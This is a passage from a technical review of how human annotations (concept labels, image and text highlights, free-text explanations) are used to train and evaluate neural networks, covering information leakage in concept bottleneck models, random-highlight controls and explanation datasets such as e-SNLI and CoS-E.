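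$$\gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\ \|\ q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

The first distribution describes the unit's value *z<sub>j</sub>* given the image, and the second describes the value predicted from the concept label alone. *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how far apart they are, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the image provides no information about the unit's value beyond what the label provides.

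For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is half the squared distance between the unit's raw score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the score, with a standard deviation of 1. In the wing example, the raw scores behind 0.71 and 0.74 are about 0.90 and 1.05. Both species have the same target, so the penalty pulls their scores together, and the noise is large enough to hide the 0.15 gap between them.

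To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties relevant to the answer off the concept list. They estimated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the units removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table compares a standard bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty. The first two datasets contain images of simple objects, and the others contain photographs.

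| Dataset | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, penalised | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the standard bottleneck was almost perfect at a task that its concepts could barely help with, so nearly all of its accuracy came from leakage. The penalty stopped this leakage but reduced it much less on the photographs, and on CIFAR-10 the reduction was about as large as the variation between runs. The penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

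On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, models trained with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, while the standard model could get worse after several corrections. On AwA2, where little information had leaked to begin with, all the models responded about equally well.

### Concepts that always occur together

A unit can also predict one concept from the pixels that show another. If the two concepts always occur together in the training images, this does not reduce accuracy, and this penalty would not catch it. The saliency maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* suggested that this happens. On the bird photographs, the unit for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour did not depend on the leg. Because of the majority vote within each species, any part of the bird that identified the species could be used to predict all of its concept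 labels.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the dataset was the cause. They generated images of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and the rank of the poker hand as the answer. In one version, each hand rank always had the same three cards, so the two and four of hearts appeared only together. In another, they drew the cards at random from the full pack, which removed the correlations.

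Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both versions. With random cards, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive saliency on the correct card, where an even spread would give a third. With fixed hands, most concepts had a low share. The four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands, had higher shares. But several other cards also appeared in more than one hand and still had low shares, so appearing in more than one hand was not enough to raise a card's share.

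Furby and colleagues also measured how well each unit predicted the other concepts, relative to how well the true labels did. The score was 0.26 for fixed hands and 0.21 for random cards, where 0 is ideal. This gap is weak evidence, because Parisini and colleagues found that the same score is well above zero even for models that cannot leak.

The result was less clear for chest X-rays. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a large public collection, with 13 findings as concepts. They compared the full collection with versions restricted to the most common combination of three, four or five findings. In the restricted versions, the saliency maps for different findings highlighted much the same area of an image. On the full collection, the maps differed between findings and, in the examples shown, often fell within the areas radiologists had outlined.

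Even for the best finding, however, less than 40% of the positive saliency lay inside the outlines on average. The restricted versions scored higher for lung opacity, but this may only mean that all their units relied on the opacity. The restricted versions were also much smaller (one had 636 images, against 223,414 training images in the full collection), so the comparison changed dataset size as well as the correlations.

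### What the remedies can do

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 erases the difference between 0.71 and 0.74, but doesn't prevent all leakage by itself. If the concept part regularly mispredicts the wings of one species, a final layer trained on its predictions can learn to recognise the species by that mistake. Independent training prevents this because the final layer learns only from true concept values. Parisini and colleagues treat rounding combined with independent training as free of leakage by definition. However, the final layer no longer receives any indication that a concept prediction is uncertain.

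A larger weight on the concept loss also reduces leakage, but in Parisini and colleagues' experiments leakage levelled off above zero. With weights above about 10, their models learned the task poorly or leaked more.

When the concept list is incomplete, blocking the extra information lowers accuracy. With 22 bird concepts, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports an accuracy of 47.6% for an independent bottleneck and 73.3% for a model with 500 unlabelled units alongside the concepts. The paper argues for letting the information through while training the model to perform well when all its concepts are set to their true values. The unlabelled units evidently did not displace the concepts in the resulting model, since on average 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species were the same as in the independent bottleneck, against 2.0 without the additional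 training.

Partial corrections can still harm such a model. On the bird data, Verghese and colleagues found that 91% of the correction sequences they sampled made the model perform worse at some point than it did with no correction. With their added penalty, the figure was 51%. The average harm was small in both cases.

Parisini and colleagues are stricter, and consider a task unsuited to a concept-based model if the missing concepts cannot be labelled. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts do not cover, so the unit for tumour grade may encode signs of spread. A clinician who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Their position seems better for decisions that someone has to justify. The model with 73.3% accuracy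 is more useful for naming birds, but its user cannot find out what the 500 unlabelled units contributed.

More annotation can provide only some of these remedies. It can fill gaps in the concept list, which should help because removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of Parisini and colleagues' 15 comparisons. It can also replace labels for whole classes with labels for individual images. But if two findings always appear together in the X-rays, more labelling won't separate them, and the project has to find patients who have only one of the two. More labels for the same concepts on similar images would mainly raise concept accuracy, which was already almost perfect on the playing cards.

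Under joint training, a concept unit can carry information about other concepts even when every concept the answer depends on is labelled. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, all of them labelled. Each unit still predicted the other two concepts better than chance, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. Rounding, independent training and information penalties need no further labels, but developers have to choose them when they design the model.

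## Marked image regions and words

A highlight is the part of an image, or the words in a text, that an annotator marks as evidence for the answer. It shows where the evidence is. Concept labels do not record location, so a network trained on them can learn to predict a bird's leg colour from its wing. Annotators also do not need an agreed list of concepts to highlight evidence, so they can mark evidence that nobody anticipated.

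### Looking, needing and justifying

Datasets of highlights differ in what they record. Some record where people looked, usually with an eye tracker or by following the mouse. Others record what people needed to see to answer, or what they say justified the answer. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray may look at the heart and find it normal, need only the base of the right lung to diagnose pneumonia, and justify the diagnosis by outlining the opacity there. Using her gaze as the highlight would teach the network that the heart is evidence of pneumonia.

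*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the parts of a picture that people look at differ from the parts they need to recognise an object. Participants had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. One group saw the parts that other people had picked out as important for recognising the object, and reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible. A second group saw the parts that people had explored most with the mouse when they had no task, and reached its best accuracy only when the whole picture was visible. An earlier study, *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), also found that maps of what people need are at best weakly associated with maps of where they look.

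### How annotators mark images and texts

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected highlights from Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker received a blurred photograph with a question, such as how many players were visible, and rubbed the mouse over the parts they wanted to sharpen. The task had three versions. In the first, workers did not know the answer and sometimes stopped after finding two of three players. In the second, they saw both the answer and the sharp original, so they had to imagine what someone without the original would need. In the third, which worked best, they saw the answer and only the blurred photograph. Other people who saw the images from the third version answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.2% for the first version, 71.2% for the second and 80.0% for the original photographs.

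The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, covers 59,849 question-image pairs. Its highlighted regions are nearly sufficient for answering the questions, but they may include more than a person needs. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that workers add noise whenever they unblur an irrelevant region. Das and colleagues doubt that a "necessary" region can be defined in pixels, because people could often still answer with random pixels blacked out.

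The highlights also favour the middle of the picture. Maps that different people made for the same question had a rank correlation of 0.62, and a map that marks the centre of every picture had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps. A network can therefore seem to match human attention just by favouring the centre. The attention maps of the most accurate model in the comparison had a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, which fell to 0.11 when Das and colleagues left out every human map that correlated positively with the centre map.

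Linsley and colleagues turned the task into a game, ClickMe. A player saw a photograph and the name of the object in it, and painted the parts most informative for recognising it. A neural network received only the painted parts, and the player earned points if the network recognised the object within seven seconds. The game attracted 1,235 players and produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images from ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers. The maps correlated strongly with those from an earlier version in which both players were human, so Linsley and colleagues consider it unlikely that players learned what helps that particular network rather than what helps people.

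For text, annotators usually mark what justifies the answer. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it. They told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, so an unmarked phrase may still be relevant. Four annotators who worked on the same reviews averaged between 5.0 and 11.4 highlights per review. The most thorough annotator caught 80% of what the least thorough one marked, while the least thorough caught only 40% of what the most thorough one marked. One annotator took "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive verdict, and another marked part of it as support for a negative one.

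*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put these reviews and six other text datasets into a common format. The inputs range from pairs of sentences averaging 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to reports of clinical trials averaging 4,761. In several of the datasets, the original annotators had marked enough evidence to support the answer but not all of it. A model that selects good evidence the annotators skipped would seem wrong, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for some of the test documents.

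Annotation rules also affect where the marks fall. In e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For "neither", they could highlight words only in the second sentence, so a mark in the first sentence rules out that answer, whatever the marked word means.

### A loss that penalises the wrong evidence

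The method that Ross and colleagues tested on toy images uses the input gradient as its saliency map. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy summed over the examples. The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights *θ<sub>i</sub>*, which keeps the weights from growing large.

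The middle term contains the annotation. *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to class *k* for example *n*. The gradient *g<sub>nd</sub>* measures how quickly the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the classes changes when *x<sub>nd</sub>* changes slightly, where *x<sub>nd</sub>* is input value *d* of the example, such as the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 where the input should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so it is 1 outside a highlight that marks the relevant part and 0 inside. Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.

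Ross and colleagues decided against the alternative of requiring large gradients inside the highlight, because a network that is sure of its answer can rightly have small gradients even for relevant inputs, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Suppose a two-class classifier computes the probability *p* of one class from a weighted sum of pixels, and an irrelevant pixel has weight *w*. The penalty for that pixel is ((1 − 2*p*)*w*)². With *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 2, it is 2.56. Reducing *w* to 0.5 lowers it to 0.16, as intended, but so does keeping *w* at 2 and reducing *p* to 0.6. A falling penalty therefore does not prove that the network has stopped using the pixel, although the cross-entropy discourages the loss of confidence when the prediction is correct.

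Ross and colleagues also point out that setting *A* to 1 everywhere can improve performance on new data. Such a mask contains no information about which evidence is relevant, so the penalty can help for reasons unrelated to the annotator's knowledge.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. One can also delete words and see what happens to the answer. Let *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> be the probability that a model gives to class *j* for a text *x*, let *r* be the highlighted words, and let *x* \ *r* be the text without them. DeYoung and colleagues define

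$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

and Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, write the companion measure as

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that the model becomes less confident when the highlighted words are removed. For sufficiency, a low score is good, since a score near zero means that the model is about as confident with the highlighted words alone as with the whole text.

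In the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", the highlight might be "the acting is superb". Using invented probabilities for a positive review, if the model gives 0.80 for the whole sentence and 0.95 for the highlight alone, sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. The score is negative because the rest of the sentence lowers the probability. If the model gives 0.10 for "The plot drags, but", comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

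A highlight can be sufficient without being comprehensive. Suppose only "superb" is highlighted in "A superb and moving film", and the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.97 for the whole text, 0.95 for "superb" alone and 0.90 for the remaining words. Sufficiency is then 0.02, but comprehensiveness is only 0.07 because "moving" also supports the positive label.

If an explanation method selected the words, the scores test whether the explanation is faithful, but if a person selected them, the scores test whether the model depends on the evidence that the person would use.

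In both cases the model is given fragments such as "A and moving film", which would be rare in its training data, so its confidence may drop simply because the text is odd. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores whether they deleted words or replaced them with a neutral token. This suggests that the choice matters little, but both methods leave broken sentences.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) describes a similar test for questions about images. The model answers each question three times, once with all the objects in the image, once with only the relevant ones and once with only the irrelevant ones. It passes if its answer stays the same with the relevant objects and changes with the irrelevant ones.

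### Gains when the false cue is known

The clearest successes come from experiments in which the researchers planted the false cue themselves. Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in testing, compared with 96% on test digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and penalised the network for using them, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares.

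Another experiment joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that a network could use either to predict the answer. The network's accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. With a penalty on using those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

Someone who knows what the false cue is and can mark it in every example, as in these cases, can often crop it out or randomise it instead. Ross and colleagues also solved the digit problem without annotation. They trained one network, marked the pixels on which it depended most, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. The second network recovered the lost accuracy, although a person would still have to decide which of the two to trust. Such a penalty has been less effective on real X-rays. In the pneumonia experiment with reversed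 views, it raised the network's performance only to chance.

Zaidan and colleagues improved accuracy on film reviews that had no planted false cue. They made several copies of each review, each with one annotator-highlighted passage deleted, and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Most annotators took roughly twice as long to classify and highlight the reviews as to classify them alone.

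The highlights may not have had to come from people. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that automatically generated highlights were just as helpful as human ones for judging the sentiment of documents. The program selected informative phrases, however, so this result does not show that arbitrary highlights would have worked.

### Aligning vision models with ClickMe maps

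Linsley and colleagues used the ClickMe maps to train a network with an attention module, a component that strengthens or weakens the signals from different parts of the image. The maps reduced the network's error over 1,000 categories from 53.9% to 49.3%. Training the same network on boxes drawn around whole objects worked less well, which suggests the detail in the maps mattered. The maps did not help a network that lacked the attention module.

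Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, first asked whether networks already resembled people without such training. They compared the saliency maps of 84 networks with ClickMe maps, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people. The network that agreed most with people scored 38%, and networks more accurate than this one tended to score lower. As a check, they also scored a single average ClickMe map, which mostly marks the centre, as if it were the saliency map for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher.

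They then trained four networks to match the maps. Their loss rescales the saliency map and the human map to the same average and spread, keeps only the above-average parts of each, and penalises the differences at several levels of blur. Unlike the loss of Ross and colleagues, it also raises saliency inside the highlighted regions. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. Two of the other networks improved similarly, while the fourth gained a lot in agreement but very little in accuracy.

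Agreement is higher partly because the networks were trained on the same kind of map. A separate test gives better evidence that their behaviour changed. Fel and colleagues gradually revealed the important pixels in a picture and recorded how quickly people and networks became accurate at detecting an animal. The retrained networks, and the vision transformer in particular, followed the human pattern more closely, although they were not trained to do so.

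Fel and colleagues measured the accuracy gain against networks trained without any maps, so it could come from the human knowledge in the maps or from the constraint that any such loss puts on a network's gradients.

### Sufficient highlights and language models

Kamp and colleagues tested highlights on four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They added a loss that pushed each model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each token, towards the highlighted words. The tests covered 14 versions of tasks such as detecting hate speech and recognising arguments.

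Average performance improved in 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. If the highlights had no effect, random variation would still improve about half of them. When Kamp and colleagues resampled their three training runs, five of the six improvements looked consistent for BERT, the oldest of the four models. The same was true of three of the seven improvements for Pythia, two of eight for ModernBERT and none of six for GPT-Neo.

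BERT's score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on topics absent from training, but by only 1% on familiar topics. This is consistent with highlights steering a model away from vocabulary tied to a topic. But none of the other three models improved on the new topics, so the benefit may be specific to BERT.

The earlier studies that Kamp and colleagues review also had mixed results. One found accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025) found that guiding a model with highlights did not necessarily help on texts from a different domain. Another study used eye-tracking data to help models identify what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, and mostly found no improvement.

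Kamp and colleagues expected highlights to help most where they were sufficient. The evidence across datasets was too weak to support a conclusion, and across individual examples some models showed the reverse pattern. On the task where BERT gained most from highlights, the trained model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of examples with the least sufficient highlights than on the tenth with the most sufficient.

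This result follows partly from how the score is calculated, which is by subtracting the model's confidence in the correct answer given the highlight from its confidence given the whole text. The score can be high only if the model was confident in the correct answer from the whole text, and very low only if it was not. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact". The score is therefore a poor guide to which highlights are worth collecting for training.

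### The control with random highlights

A model that answers questions about photographs can often guess the answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training photographs are yellow, it can answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes such guessing because the common answers differ between its training and test sets. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to depend more on the image regions that people consider relevant, and both raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points.

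In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated this training with the wrong highlights. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In others they gave the regions random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, a dataset in which the common answers stay the same.

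| Highlights used in training | VQA-CPv2, HINT | VQA-CPv2, SCR | VQAv2, HINT | VQAv2, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

With human highlights, HINT was 8.1 points more accurate on VQA-CPv2 than the model without highlights, but only 0.1 points more accurate than with fixed random highlights. SCR with human highlights was 9.0 points more accurate than the model without them, and exactly as accurate as with fixed random ones. The differences between human, inverted and random highlights were not statistically significant. Redrawing the random highlights on every pass made no difference either, so the improvement did not depend on highlighting the same regions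 each time.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to disrupted training. With any kind of highlight, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They argue that the model lost some of the habitual answers, which helped on VQA-CPv2 and hurt on VQAv2, where those answers were still useful. To check this, they replaced the highlights with a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. This loss raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9% when applied to only 1% of the training questions.

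With human highlights, HINT and SCR relied on relevant regions slightly more often than with the other highlights, but the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. HINT also lost slightly less accuracy on VQAv2 with human highlights than with random ones, but SCR did not.

Training a network with highlights adds both the annotators' knowledge and a second loss, which constrains the network whatever the highlights mark. Comparing it with training without highlights therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge. Random highlights keep the second loss but remove the knowledge, so only the difference in results between human and random highlights can be credited to the annotators.

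For a fair test, the random highlights should match the human ones in number and size, and researchers should tune the loss weight equally carefully for both. On photographs, marks scattered evenly over the image are too weak a control because human marks cluster near the centre. Giving each image the human map from a different image would be better because it preserves the clustering. If a network trained on exchanged ClickMe maps gained as much accuracy as the one that Fel and colleagues trained, the benefit would not depend on the maps showing where each object's important parts are. It is also unclear whether the gain from radiologists' cursor tracings on chest X-rays depended on the tracings' locations, because that study had no control with exchanged or random tracings.

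Poor human highlights can also make the comparison with random ones understate the value of annotation. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that researchers often train and test these methods on questions for which the model's input lacks the relevant visual information. They also tend to treat an object as relevant because it overlaps the marked location. In the GQA dataset, this produced an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, against 2.6 when the objects also had to match in meaning, so more than half of the 5.4 were irrelevant. This much noise makes human highlights more like random ones. Random highlights still reproduced the gains of HINT and SCR in full, so those gains cannot be credited to the human highlights, but the experiment does not rule out a benefit from more accurate ones. Shrestha and colleagues still consider this kind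 of training a good direction for research, and they recommend testing it on artificially generated datasets in which the relevant region is known for every question.

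## Free-text explanations

A free-text explanation is one or more sentences in which an annotator says why an answer is right. Unlike a highlight, it can include facts that are not in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of two contradictory sentences, one about a dog running on a track and the other about the same dog running around its yard. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but only an explanation can add that people don't usually have a race track in their yard. Annotators can also use an explanation to point out that something is absent. If a comment contains no personal attack, for example, there are no words to highlight as evidence.

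Free-text explanations also differ from visible thoughts because annotators write them when they already know the answer. The radiologists who reasoned aloud over chest X-rays voiced doubts and considered other diagnoses as they read. Someone justifying a given answer has less reason to do either. Researchers often supply the answer, and the annotator may disagree with it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that the explanation may then be little more than a guess, and recommend asking annotators whether they accept the answer.

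### e-SNLI and CoS-E

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) added explanations to SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs labelled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Mechanical Turk workers saw each pair and its label, highlighted the essential words, and wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. For entailment, they had to justify every part of the second sentence that was missing from the first, while one reason was enough for the other two labels. The explanation also had to make sense on its own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

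The web page rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or copied either sentence. Many workers still filled in a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". Camburu and colleagues searched for such templates and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched. They then graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was 19.6% for entailment, partly because workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons. Some later users filter the data further. *NILE* (2020), for example, left out the roughly 3% of training examples whose explanation repeated a whole sentence from the pair.

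Even after the rewriting, most e-SNLI explanations follow one of 28 patterns, each tied to a label. Wiegreffe and Marasović don't consider this a fault in itself, since an entailment may need no more explanation than "X is another form of Y". They advise researchers to run a pilot study first and build any structure that people naturally use into the annotation form.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) presents CoS-E, a smaller dataset of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. It has 8,560 explanations for questions with three choices and 10,962 for a later version with five choices. One worker per question saw the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and explained why that answer was the most appropriate. The rules were looser than for e-SNLI. Explanations needed at least four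 words but did not have to make sense on their own. Rajani and colleagues also had workers replace template explanations such as "this is the only option that is correct".

Wiegreffe and Marasović found that the false and misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" also got through as the explanation for 529 different questions in the later version, nearly 5% of the total. They suspect that one worker wrote it each time. Some researchers consider the dataset unusable. In the first version, 58% of the explanations contained the correct answer. Other explanations ruled out the wrong choices. Rajani and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the questions are hard to reason about even for people.

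### Other datasets, and the difficulty of scoring

Wiegreffe and Marasović's review covers 65 datasets with highlights, free-text explanations or more structured ones, nearly all in English. The free-text group includes explanations of driving decisions (about 26,000), of moves in arcade games (2,000) and of what is happening in film-like scenes (about 290,000). Most came from paid crowd workers, but a few projects reused existing text, such as the concluding paragraphs of fact-checking articles.

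Reusing existing annotations is cheap but can introduce errors. SNLI-VE replaced the first sentence of each SNLI pair with the photograph it had originally captioned, and kept the second sentence. e-SNLI-VE then added the explanations from e-SNLI. The workers who wrote the second sentences had never seen the photographs, so many labels no longer fitted the new pairs. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having people edit such material. They also doubt that people can explain every task well, and give detecting deception and predicting whether an offender will reoffend as examples.

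A trained model's explanations are hard to score because people word correct explanations in many ways. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. Their first model scored 22.40 against human explanations, and one human explanation scored 22.51 against two others. The model scored about as well as a person, but when they read 80 of its explanations for pairs it had labelled correctly, only 35% were right. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers who test on e-SNLI therefore compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. With 80 explanations, the margin of error on that 35% is about 10 percentage points.

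### Answer first or explanation first

Researchers can train a model to answer and then explain, or to explain and then answer. Camburu and colleagues tried both. Their answer-first model labelled 83.96% of the sentence pairs correctly, against 84.01% for the same network trained without explanations. For the explanation-first version, they trained one network to write an explanation from the two sentences and another to choose the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.7%, but 64% of the explanations were correct, a higher share than with the answer-first model. Part of that improvement came from a better text generator, since with a simpler one 50% were correct.

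When a model answers before it explains, the explanation can't have caused the answer. It could still be accurate if both came from the same internal process, but a large network might learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) proposes two tests of whether answers and explanations are linked. One adds noise inside the model and checks whether they deteriorate together. The other uses gradients to check whether they depend on the same input words. A version of the language model T5 did well on both. The tests can detect explanations unrelated to the answers, but a model can pass them without its explanations being faithful.

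With the explanation-first order, researchers can test the explanation's influence more directly by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, and their model's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. The explanation evidently influenced the answer, even though the model also received the question. In Camburu and colleagues' design, the explanation must influence the answer because it is the second network's only input.

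This still doesn't reveal how the first network arrived at its explanation. It may have settled on a label early and then chosen wording typical of that label. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the label from human explanations alone, and it was right 96.8% of the time. With phrasing that informative, an explanation could pass on the right label even if the reason it gives is wrong. (The next section takes up the same problem for written thoughts.)

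Hiding the input from the second network also has a drawback, because some explanations make sense only with the question. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is that this "usually indicates a good time". From that explanation alone, the network has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". On the five-choice questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.6% with the human explanation alone and 80.8% with the question as well. Accuracy with the explanation alone fell to 45.5% when the explanations were written by a model given only the question and choices. On e-SNLI, where annotators had to write self-contained explanations, adding the sentence pair raised accuracy by only one point.

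### Simulatability

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. To score an explanation, researchers compare how often the observer predicts the model's answer, right or wrong, with the explanation and without it. An explanation that simply restates the answer would do very well. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction for this. (Their "leakage" is an explanation giving away the answer, and has nothing to do with concept units.)

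For example *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer from the input and the explanation, and *b<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the observer does so from the input alone. Let *k<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the explanation alone is enough. The score is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(a_i-b_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(a_i-b_i)\right]$$

where *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations give the answer away and raise the observer's accuracy on those examples from 70% to 98%. The other 100 are confusing and lower it from 50% to 45%. The plain average is a gain of 24.7 percentage points. The adjusted score is (28 − 5)/2 = 11.5 points, because the few explanations that don't give the answer away count as much as the many that do. The adjustment reduces the inflation without removing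 it, since a restated answer still earns credit in its own group.

Hase and colleagues used a T5 model as the observer and checked it against people. With this observer, they estimated that human explanations reveal the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They don't regard this as a defect, because a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. The rate also depends on the observer. When Rajani and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers CoS-E explanations without the questions, the workers picked the right answer only 52% of the time. An observer trained on thousands of explanations probably picks up cues in the wording that ordinary readers miss, so its high score is weak evidence that people would understand the model being explained any better.

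### Accuracy and calibration

Early results on accuracy were mixed. Rajani and colleagues gave the answering model machine-written explanations in training and testing. This raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on the three-choice questions but lowered it from 56.7% to 55.7% on the five-choice questions.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested this more widely, on 18 datasets ranging from arithmetic to sentiment analysis. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 training examples, and the researchers kept only the explanations that led to the correct answer. They trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, to write the explanation and then the answer, and another copy to give only the answer. Training with explanations raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four arithmetic datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets.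 Training larger models or using stronger models to write the explanations did not remove the losses.

The content of the explanations seems to be responsible for the lower accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to the level of answer-only training. They also read 100 cases that only the model trained with explanations got wrong. The reasoning was faulty in 57, missed the point in 18, and merely repeated the problem in 23. In only two did the answer not follow from the explanation. In one case, a news story reported that a computer company had postponed a conference. The model's explanation focused on the company's decisions, and the model classified the story as business instead of technology.

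By reliability, Zhu and colleagues mean calibration. They had each model answer every question ten times, took the most common answer, and counted its share of the ten as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where *B<sub>m</sub>* is one group, *N* the number of answers, and acc and conf the group's accuracy and average confidence. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.7, and the other half are right as often as the model expects, the error is 0.10.

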